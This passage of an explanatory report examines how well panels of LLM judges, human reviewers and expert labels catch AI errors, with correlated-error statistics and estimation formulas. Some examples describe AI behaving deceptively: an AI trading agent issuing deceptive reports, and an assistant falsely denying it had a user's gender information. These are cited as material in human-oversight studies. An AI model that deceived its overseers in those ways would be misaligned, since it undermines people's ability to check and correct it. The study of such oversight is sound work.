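Kohli repeated the experiment on other datasets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two chatbot answers. To estimate how accurate an independent panel would be, Kohli simulated judges who had the real judges' error rates but made their mistakes independently of one another.

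| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on the main task, a difference well within chance, and did worse than its best member on the other three tasks. On the main task, removing any one of six judges improved the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points, probably because that model's errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

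More complex ways of combining the judges' votes made little difference. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree with each other. The best stable result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised the panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A method that gives less weight to judges with correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but it did worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI.

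Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the randomness of the answers hardly affected the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason in writing reduced it to 1.94. This may be because the models reason in similar ways and so reach the same wrong conclusions.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The average error correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

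Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the most common human answer was sometimes only one of several defensible ones. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on RewardBench, which has fixed reference labels.

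The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify that judge only by scoring all nine against the reference labels. The best judge also differed between tasks. It was Qwen3-32B on the main task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Someone without labels might pick any of the nine, and their average accuracy on the main task was 67.5%, about 4.5 points below the panel's. Earlier research that favored panels compared them with the average judge, as Kohli points out, so those results are consistent with these.

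### When does a panel beat its best member?

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a panel that beat all of its members. The researchers, who work at Amazon, needed to check labels for 12,726 products in four languages. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated detail was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. For example, if the description says a laptop stand has a "silver finish", the color "silver" is correct, "black" is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is impossible to determine because the text doesn't mention weight.

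Seven models, each given three different prompts, made up 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet their majority vote was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88% for the average one.

Different models helped more than different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. This is because judges' errors were less correlated when they used different models (0.34 on average) than when they used the same one (0.53). Mixing families therefore had a clear benefit here, although much of the comparison is between one model and another, not between a model and its close relatives.

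The formula for effective votes doesn't directly describe a majority vote, which partly explains how 2.6 effective votes can produce a real improvement when 2.2 to 2.5 produced none. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes what happens when errors are averaged. A majority vote fails only when more than half of the judges are wrong together (or, with three possible answers, when a wrong answer gets the most votes), and two panels with the same average correlation can differ greatly in how often that happens.

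Suppose nine judges each get 100 of 1,000 discharge summaries wrong. On the first panel, exactly four judges are wrong on each of 225 summaries and everyone is right about the rest, so the majority is always right. On the second panel, all nine judges are wrong on the same 33 summaries, and each judge's other 67 mistakes are spread at random over the rest. The majority is wrong on those 33 and almost never otherwise. Even so, both panels have an average error correlation of about 0.31 and about 2.6 effective votes.

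Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion out of about two effective votes. That fairly describes the methods in the study, but the example shows that having few effective votes doesn't prove a panel is useless. The hospital would also need to know how often most of its judges are wrong on the same summary.

The result in *SynthAVE* also has a weakness. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without review whenever the panel's majority matched the label the data generator had originally assigned, which settled 88.9% of the labels. In those cases the panel was correct by definition, so any single judge that disagreed with it was counted as wrong.

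An expert later reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. The researchers estimated from this that about 2.4% of all accepted labels were wrong, or about 2.1% of the whole dataset. Correcting for these errors would reduce the panel's accuracy from 95.2% to about 93.1%. The best single judge's accuracy could be between 90% and 94.2%, depending on how many of the panel's mistakes it shared. If it shared none, it would be slightly ahead of the panel, but this is unlikely because a judge on a panel will usually share some of the panel's mistakes. A second expert overturned only five of the 400 labels, and at that rate the panel would be ahead by more than a percentage point even if the judge shared none of its mistakes.

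Other recent evidence is closer to Kohli's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested panels of judges on seven sets of rated material, taking the median of each panel's ratings. No panel was clearly better than the best single judge, even with more capable models. In 82 of 83 cases where a specialized judge called Jev was confident and wrong, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer.

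Panels seem most likely to help when the judges are about equally good and have different weaknesses, and least likely when one judge is much better than the rest, since the weaker ones can outvote it. On SNLI, the best judge was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel for this reason. But the judges in *SynthAVE* also varied a lot in accuracy, with the worst right only 76% of the time, so a wide range of ability doesn't always stop a panel from helping.

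### What does agreement within a panel tell you?

Agreement among a panel's judges gives some information about which verdicts to trust, even when the panel is no more accurate than its best member. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items where they all agreed, while the majority was right on 63.1% of the other 681. The panel in *SynthAVE* was right on 98.8% of products when more than 85% of the judges agreed and on 65.1% when fewer than half supported the leading answer, though the way the researchers accepted labels inflates the first figure.

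But unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks. If Kohli's judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were, or 29 items. A person who reviewed every item on which at least one judge disagreed would have to read 681 of the 1,000 items and would still miss those 29 mistakes.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable in the product study, where an expert checked a sample of 100 and found no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. Reading a color from a short description is also easier than interpreting an ambiguous sentence. A hospital can't assume either figure applies to discharge summaries, so it would have to check a sample of its own unanimous verdicts.

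If the panel is meant to catch dangerous mistakes, letting a single objection trigger a review may be safer than taking a majority vote, as with the three cardiologists earlier.

Extra judges often cost little. *SynthAVE* reports a cost of about 2.3 cents per product for all 21 judges. The greater danger is that staff treat nine approvals as nine independent checks and stop looking for errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this by estimating when a panel's agreement on factual claims is likely to hide a shared error. It then sends the risky approvals to a verifier that checks the claims against source material.

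Before paying for a panel, the hospital could have doctors label a sample of its own generator's summaries and run every candidate judge on them. Kohli's estimates of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items. That many labels would also roughly rank the individual judges, which may be enough to show that one good verifier is sufficient. The hospital should also include summaries with known mistakes to see which mistakes every judge misses.

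## Are human errors more independent of the model's errors?

People probably share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model does, but the overlap is still large. In a study from October 2026, groups of three people were right on 37% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. Groups that saw suggested answers from Sonnet were right on 21%. The participants were not specialists, and very few studies have measured how often specialists and language models get the same cases wrong.

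### How much do people's errors overlap with a model's?

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. The questions resemble tasks people face when overseeing AI systems, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction or whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive. Three people answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same questions.

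| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A chooser that picked the right answer whenever either the people or Sonnet had it would score 78.0%, nearly 13 points better than Sonnet alone, even though the people were slightly less accurate than Sonnet.

But the people tended to be wrong on the same questions as Sonnet. They were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of those questions, the same as on everything else. As a result, the people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of all questions, compared with the 13% expected under independence.

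On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, people's errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

The gap between 0.41 and 0.60 is good evidence for these questions and these two models, but it may not hold for others. Chen's average correlations between pairs of models on other benchmarks were 0.38 and 0.46, about the same as the 0.41 for people here. A different pair of models might therefore have shared fewer errors than Sonnet and Gemini. But correlations depend heavily on the questions, so Chen's figures don't show that people are no better than a second model.

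The main limitation is that the participants were crowd workers from the platform Prolific, not domain experts. Shi and colleagues also chose datasets on which models make many mistakes. They kept a dataset only if a test model scored below 70% on a sample, and rejected one on spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, which would have left people few errors to correct. The 12.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often a reviewer would correct a model on routine work.

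### Which of the model's mistakes did people correct?

People and Sonnet differed partly in how cautious they were. On one group of household-robot tasks, people rightly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet also rightly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people rightly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. A model instructed to be more careful might have caught many of the same unsafe tasks, but it would also have refused more safe ones.

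Sonnet was more likely than people to call reports deceptive when they came from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. It wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and people wrongly called two deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also recognized four deceptive reports that people missed.

Other errors followed a pattern that a simple program could detect. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, each question came with several proposed answers, and usually only one was true. When people disagreed with Sonnet's verdict on a question where it had marked more than one answer as true, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When they disagreed on a question where it had marked exactly one, people were right 20 times and Sonnet 133 times. A reviewer with limited time could focus on questions where Sonnet marked several answers as true.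 However, Shi and colleagues found this pattern after the fact, so it would need to be tested on new questions.

### Do specialists make different mistakes from models?

There is little evidence on specialists. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) write in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that, to their knowledge, no hospital has published a full count, from its own cases, of how often both its unaided clinicians and a language model were right, both were wrong, or only one was right.

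The best available comparison is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It compared 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, many of them still in training, with those of five language models on 2,133 written practice cases. Each physician and model could list several possible diagnoses. The models left out the right one in 34% to 54% of cases. A physician named it in 51% of all cases, but in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed.

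These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.3, so the physicians were a partly independent check. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely than two wrong models to put the same wrong diagnosis first. Groups of five physicians did better still, naming the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases a model had missed.

The models in that study included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Specialists may have much less to correct with a newer model. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with senior and intermediate physicians on 40 cases. It counted a group as right if more than half of the group's diagnoses were accurate.

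| Who was right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both groups of physicians and the model | 16 |
| Senior physicians and the model | 7 |
| The model only | 13 |
| Nobody | 4 |

The physicians' errors differed from the model's, since the model was right on 20 cases that at least one group got wrong. But neither group was right on any of the four cases that the model missed, so their verdicts would not have caught any of its errors. Forty rare diseases are a small and unusual sample, and individual physicians may have been right on some of the four. Even so, the result shows that a checker can make many errors that the model doesn't make and still fail to catch the model's errors.

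Researchers have counted shared errors more often in radiology, though usually for AI systems that read images rather than for language models. One lung study, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, found 68 nodules that only the radiologists detected and 91 that only the AI detected. Both missed nodules in 89 patients. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI failed to locate 13 cancerous lesions. Human readers also found those lesions hard to detect, with a median error rate of 62.6%.

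A pilot study, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, looks more encouraging. The AI did badly on seven of 30 cases and the radiologists on six, with only one case in common. That is consistent with independent errors, which would overlap on 1.4 cases on average, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

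The way researchers establish the right answer can also hide shared errors. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, the AI was wrong on 68 of 1,143 cases and radiologists who could consult it were wrong on 76. They disagreed on 144 cases, which is exactly 68 plus 76, so the study recorded no case that both got wrong. The researchers probably investigated disagreements and took agreement as correct, in which case a fracture that both missed would not be counted.

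A specialist's objection to the AI's output seems to be more informative when the specialist has more experience. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, junior residents were right in 33% of their disagreements with the AI, and consultants were right in 45%. Objections shared by several specialists are stronger evidence. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them.

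A hospital needs a lot of cases to measure how often its clinicians and a model are both wrong. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and a model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, or about seven. In the example both are wrong on 15, about twice as many, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1.

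With so few shared errors, chance has a large effect on the count. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should set a limit in advance, for example 1.2 times the number of shared errors expected by chance, and reject a model that exceeds it. If the count is too uncertain to show whether the model exceeds the limit, the hospital should label more cases or restrict the model's use. Even a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would be clearly below the limit in only 3% of 1,000-case audits. With 20,000 cases, the figure rises to 60%, but few hospitals can afford expert labels for that many.

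### What happens when people see the AI's answer first?

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. Participants saw the suggestions in random order and did not see how confident Sonnet was. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the participant.

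| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggestions: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's suggestions: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's split questions: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's split questions: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With a model's help, participants' accuracy rose on the questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. It fell by more on the questions the model got wrong, by 16.1 and 14.4 points, but each model was wrong on only a little over a third of the questions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For a person whose job is to catch the model's errors, the help removed about 40% of the benefit, a loss that overall accuracy doesn't show.

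The figures in the table imply that the error correlation between people and the model rose from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7 when people had AI help. The correlation between Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60, so people with AI help were no more independent of the model than a second model was.

Showing participants several suggestions did not protect them from the model's errors. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of participants who chose from the list picked the right suggestion in the deception dataset, and 16% did in a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Gemini's method often left participants little to answer. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

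One question shows how a plausible reason can mislead people. An AI assistant had told a user that their "demographic trend" made an eating disorder statistically less likely, which assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unaided participants recognized the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's preferred suggestion was that the reply was truthful, and two of the three participants who saw it agreed. In another case, all three participants with suggestions chose a wrong verdict, but with less confidence than the unaided group had in the right one. They seem to have followed the suggestion despite their doubts.

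These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies with different participants and have no record of random assignment. On two datasets, the models had web search when answering on their own but not when helping people, so some of the damage may come from poor suggestions. On one of those datasets, a set of factual questions, overall accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions.

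An experiment with radiologists gives better evidence of cause, because the same people read mammograms with correct and incorrect suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even long experience did not prevent the drop. The researchers made the suggestions themselves and presented them as the output of a new AI product, and errors were unusually common, so the drop could be different in ordinary practice.

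The model's answers can also depend on the clinician's. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. The hospital should leave the cardiologist's opinion out of the prompt if it wants its verifier to be a separate check on the cardiologist.

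*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, including some from dermatologists and endoscopists, to compare giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI decide separately. Deciding separately was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average, but it required another person to break any tie.

The independent method was more accurate overall because it did better on cases where the AI was right, which made up 77% of the total. Where the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. Advised people who already had the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them, but the tiebreakers decided against the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer, so those who chose it made the same mistake on their own.

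AI help doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a score for errors that participants shared fell from 47.1 without AI to 25.7 with AI during the task. This may partly reflect their higher accuracy with AI, since people who make fewer errors have fewer to share. The score compares participants only with each other, so it doesn't measure whether their remaining errors matched the AI's.

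### Can a program choose between the human and the model?

Reaching the perfect chooser's 78.0% would require knowing which answers are right. Shi and colleagues tried to get some of that benefit with automatic rules, most of which used the model's confidence, the person's confidence or both. Across 260 set-ups, the rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. This estimate is generous because the researchers counted only the rule that did best on the test questions in each set-up.

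When the researchers paired Sonnet with unaided people, the better rules beat Sonnet by about 0.9 points over all the test questions, while a perfect chooser would have beaten it by about 12.

Confidence is not a good enough guide to who is right. If you take one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement among the three human participants, the figure is 64%. Models can also be consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule blocked 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five runs. Another rule always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

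Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decide whether a person or the model should answer it. Its instructions drew on an earlier study's findings about where people outperform models, but on average the results were no better than those of the model alone. Knowing where people do better on one set of tasks may not help much on another.

### Why did an AI assistant help with court filings?

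*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from AI help. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Before granting one to a company that buys old debts, a court in Los Angeles must check that the company's documents meet more than a dozen legal requirements. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages.

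The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict and an explanation that quoted the filing. Software had checked that the quotations appeared in the filing, and students could open the highlighted page. The reference labels were the majority verdicts of three other trained law students.

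| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across the study's seven requirements, the assistant raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0%, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. Errors about the written-off balance fell by 62%. The largest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact.

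Much of the improvement came from fewer false rejections, and the evidence that the assistant helped students catch defects is more limited. In 18 cases, the amount requested exceeded what the original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, and unaided students caught 11. But of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to block the judgment, students with the assistant caught nine and unaided students caught eight.

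The assistant's higher accuracy could explain most of the contrast with Shi and colleagues' results. The court assistant was right about 93% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet. In the complementarity study, participants who saw Sonnet's suggestions gained 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and lost 16.1 where it was wrong. If the same effects applied to an assistant that was right 93% of the time, accuracy would change by

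0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1 ≈ +5.7 points

This is close to the 5.3 points that Worledge and colleagues found. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that people could over-rely on the court assistant as much as on Sonnet and still become more accurate. The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they tended to do slightly worse on those cases than unaided students.

The quotations probably also helped. A student can compare a quoted payment date with the highlighted page in seconds, whereas a participant who reads Sonnet's reason for calling a message truthful has to work through the whole problem again. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. But Worledge and colleagues did not test a version of their assistant without quotations, so their experiment can't show how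 much the quotations helped.

Narrow questions may help only if someone competent writes them. In the court study, lawyers and court staff worked out the requirements. Gemini also divided questions into narrow parts, but it chose the parts itself and sometimes misled people. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Gemini's final answer was right, but participants saw only the parts. All three started from different facts that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

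The court study also differs from the hospital's problem because the students were checking documents that companies had filed, not ones GPT-4.1 had written. If the hospital used the same model to draft a summary and to help the cardiologist check it, the cardiologist might overlook whatever the model had missed in its own draft.

### What did a scientist catch that AI agents missed?

Having evidence that people could inspect for themselves was also important in a set of X-ray experiments. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist directed a team of AI agents at a laboratory in New York. The agents operated the instrument, analyzed the measurements and chose where to measure next. The researchers kept every message from three sessions and traced who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error.

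The scientist often noticed problems by looking at plots. In one session, a setting was supposed to let the agents place measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent checked and confirmed it, but the scientist saw on a map that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting had no effect, and another agent corrected the code. The scientist also noticed that the agents had fitted directions to data with no real peak, and that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure.

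The agents tended to find errors by reading code, logs and files. They also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. When the scientist gave the standard distance between the sample and the detector, an agent used calibration data to show that the figure was inaccurate.

The scientist caught between 8% and 18% of the corrected errors, not counting the scientist's own, while writing less than 1% of the text in the logs. Agents caught most of the others, in their own work or each other's. These shares are approximate because an AI model did most of the labeling. Checks by people and other models did confirm most of the sequences they examined.

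The experiments involved one scientist at one instrument, and another scientist might have caught more or fewer errors. The scientist worked with the agents throughout, so the results don't measure independent judgment. The logs include only errors that someone eventually noticed, so the count leaves out any that the scientist and all the agents missed.

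## How can scarce expert time be combined with AI and mechanical checks?

A hospital with 10,000 discharge summaries may have time for a doctor to read only a few hundred. Having the doctor read a random sample shows the hospital how often its summaries are wrong, while having the doctor read the most doubtful ones catches more errors but gives a misleading estimate of how often the rest are wrong. Most hospitals will need some of both, and they should use an ordinary program for anything it can settle, such as whether the items in a stroke score add up to the stated total.

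### How do a few expert labels correct a verifier's score?

Suppose an AI verifier accepts 88.5% of the summaries. Some of those are wrong, and some of the rejected ones are right, so 88.5% isn't the share of summaries that are right. To estimate that share, the hospital needs two more figures, which it can get from a sample that doctors have labeled. One is the share of right summaries that the verifier accepts (a), and the other is the share of wrong summaries that it rejects (r). If θ is the true share of right summaries, the verifier's overall acceptance rate is

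p = aθ + (1 − r)(1 − θ)

The first term covers right summaries that it accepts and the second covers wrong ones that it accepts. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

If the verifier accepts 88.5% of all summaries, including 95% of the correct ones, and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, the true share of correct summaries is (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.65, or 90%.

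Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI verifiers and shows that uncorrected scores tend to be too high for weak generators and too low for strong ones. For the hospital's verifier, the crossover is at a true accuracy of 85.7%. A generator that is right half the time would score 62.5%, so the uncorrected gap between the two generators is 26 points, when the real gap is 40.

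### How much uncertainty does a small sample add?

A random sample of 200 summaries would contain about 180 right ones and only 20 wrong ones. The verifier should reject about 14 of those 20, but by chance it could easily reject 11 or 17. The corrected score would then be 87% or 92% instead of 90%.

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² r(1 − r)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + r − 1)²

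Here n is the number of outputs the verifier judges, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the labeled sample. Running the verifier on more summaries shrinks the first term at little cost, but only more expert labels shrink the other two terms. With 200 labels, the hospital's estimate is 90% plus or minus about 5.5 points.

The formula can give impossible results when it relies on very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether the items that models recommended were in a catalog. For films, the labeled sample included only three items missing from the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

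A weak verifier causes a similar problem, because a + r − 1 is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. The smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* accepted about 88% of right answers but also 79% of wrong ones. With that model as the verifier, a one-point error in the acceptance rate would move the corrected score by about 11 points.

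Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. This isn't a general rule, because the verifier in the example accepts 30% of all outputs and also 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected score is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. The hospital would need about 240 labels for an interval that narrow.

They also suggest labeling a small pilot sample and using it to decide how many right and wrong outputs to label. But the hospital doesn't know which summaries are wrong until a doctor has read them. It can't just look for more wrong ones among the summaries the verifier rejected, because that would make the verifier seem to reject a larger share of wrong summaries than it does.

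### What is prediction-powered inference?

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the doctors' labels more directly. The hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Doctors label a random 200 of the 10,000 summaries and find that 184 (92%) are right.
2. The verifier judges the same 200 and accepts 180 (90%), so on this sample its score is two points too low.
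3. The verifier judges the other 9,800 summaries and accepts 88.5%.
4. The hospital adds the two missing points and gets an estimate of 90.5%.

The doctors' sample seems to have been slightly easier than the rest, since the verifier accepted more of it. That is why the estimate is lower than the doctors' own 92%. In symbols, with v for the verifier's verdict and e for the expert's (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the estimator is

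θ̂ = (1/N) Σ vᵢ + (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − vⱼ)

The first sum runs over the N summaries that only the verifier judged, and the second over the n summaries that both judged.

If the verifier is poor, this estimate can be less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. A refined version averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the expert-only estimate when the verifier's verdicts correlate less with the expert labels. This table shows the margins of error for the hospital's verifier, assuming 200 random expert labels and a true rate of 90%.

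| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Doctors' labels alone | ± 4.2 points |
| Score correction | ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined | ± 3.3 points |

Score correction does worse here than ignoring the verifier, because it uses the labels only to measure the verifier's accuracy and not to estimate directly how many summaries are right.

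Score correction might let the hospital reuse its labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that prediction-powered inference needs labels for each generator's own outputs, whereas score correction can apply one set of labels to several generators if the verifier's error rates stay the same. They may not, because verifiers are more lenient towards models that resemble them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs of review comments to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the labeled pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for such pairs, and they acknowledge that they did not test this.

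Both methods also treat the experts' labels as correct. If the doctors miss errors, the corrected score estimates how many summaries the doctors would approve, which could be quite different from how many are correct.

### Why can't a verifier replace most of the expert labels?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a verifier is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even if the verifier is run on millions more outputs.

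The saving depends on R, the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the experts'. At best, each expert label does the work of

1 / (1 − R²)

labels. For the hospital's verifier, R² is about 0.37, so 200 labels do the work of about 320. Dorner and colleagues proved that R² can't exceed one half if the verifier's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the generator's accuracy. Each label is then worth at most two.

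Suppose the generator gets 900 of 1,000 summaries right, and a verifier rejects all 100 wrong ones but also 100 right ones. The verifier agrees with the doctors on 90%, which equals the generator's accuracy, so the theorem applies. Each label is worth 1.8, close to the limit. A verifier that approved every summary would also agree with the doctors on 90%, so the theorem applies to any verifier that is right no more often than that. This standard becomes harder to beat as generators improve. When the generator is right 99% of the time, a verifier that is right 98% of the time falls short.

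This is a particular problem for frontier models, the newest and most capable ones, because they may well be better than any model available to check them. Developers would then still need at least half as many expert labels as they would without a verifier, and fewer experts can judge the answers.

A verifier can agree with experts on most outputs without reducing the number of expert labels needed. If a generator is right 95% of the time and a verifier rejects 5% of its outputs at random, the verifier will agree with the experts 90.5% of the time and estimate the generator's accuracy correctly on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are wrong, so they save no expert labels.

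In experiments with models that are now old, Dorner and colleagues found that a label was usually worth less than two, and often much less. The exceptions were mostly strong models judging much weaker ones. The proof itself doesn't depend on the generation of models, but it does depend on some conditions:

- The experts label a random sample. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each separately can help somewhat, though it rarely more than doubled the value of a label when they tested the strongest models.
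- The method has to be unbiased for every generator, without assuming that the verifier's error rates carry over from one generator to another. Score correction with reused labels gets around the limit only by making that assumption.
- The verifier has no large advantage from the task itself. If it makes half as many mistakes as the generator, for example because checking is much easier than writing, the limit rises from two to four.

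The hospital can act on the last condition by giving the verifier the patient's full record, which may make it much more accurate than a generator that saw only part of the record.

### Which outputs should experts read?

The hospital can use a corrected score to work out how many summaries are wrong, but not which ones. Zhang and Martinez found that with a weak verifier, adding labeled cases improved the estimate of the overall rate but not the verdicts on individual items. Someone still has to choose which summaries the doctors will read, and each way of choosing misses different errors.

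| Doctors read | What it is good for | Errors that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | Measuring the overall error rate | Nearly all of those outside the sample |
| Cases where the verifier is unsure | Catching errors in difficult cases | Errors the verifier confidently accepts |
| Cases where several verifiers disagree | Catching errors that at least one verifier notices | Errors all the verifiers accept |
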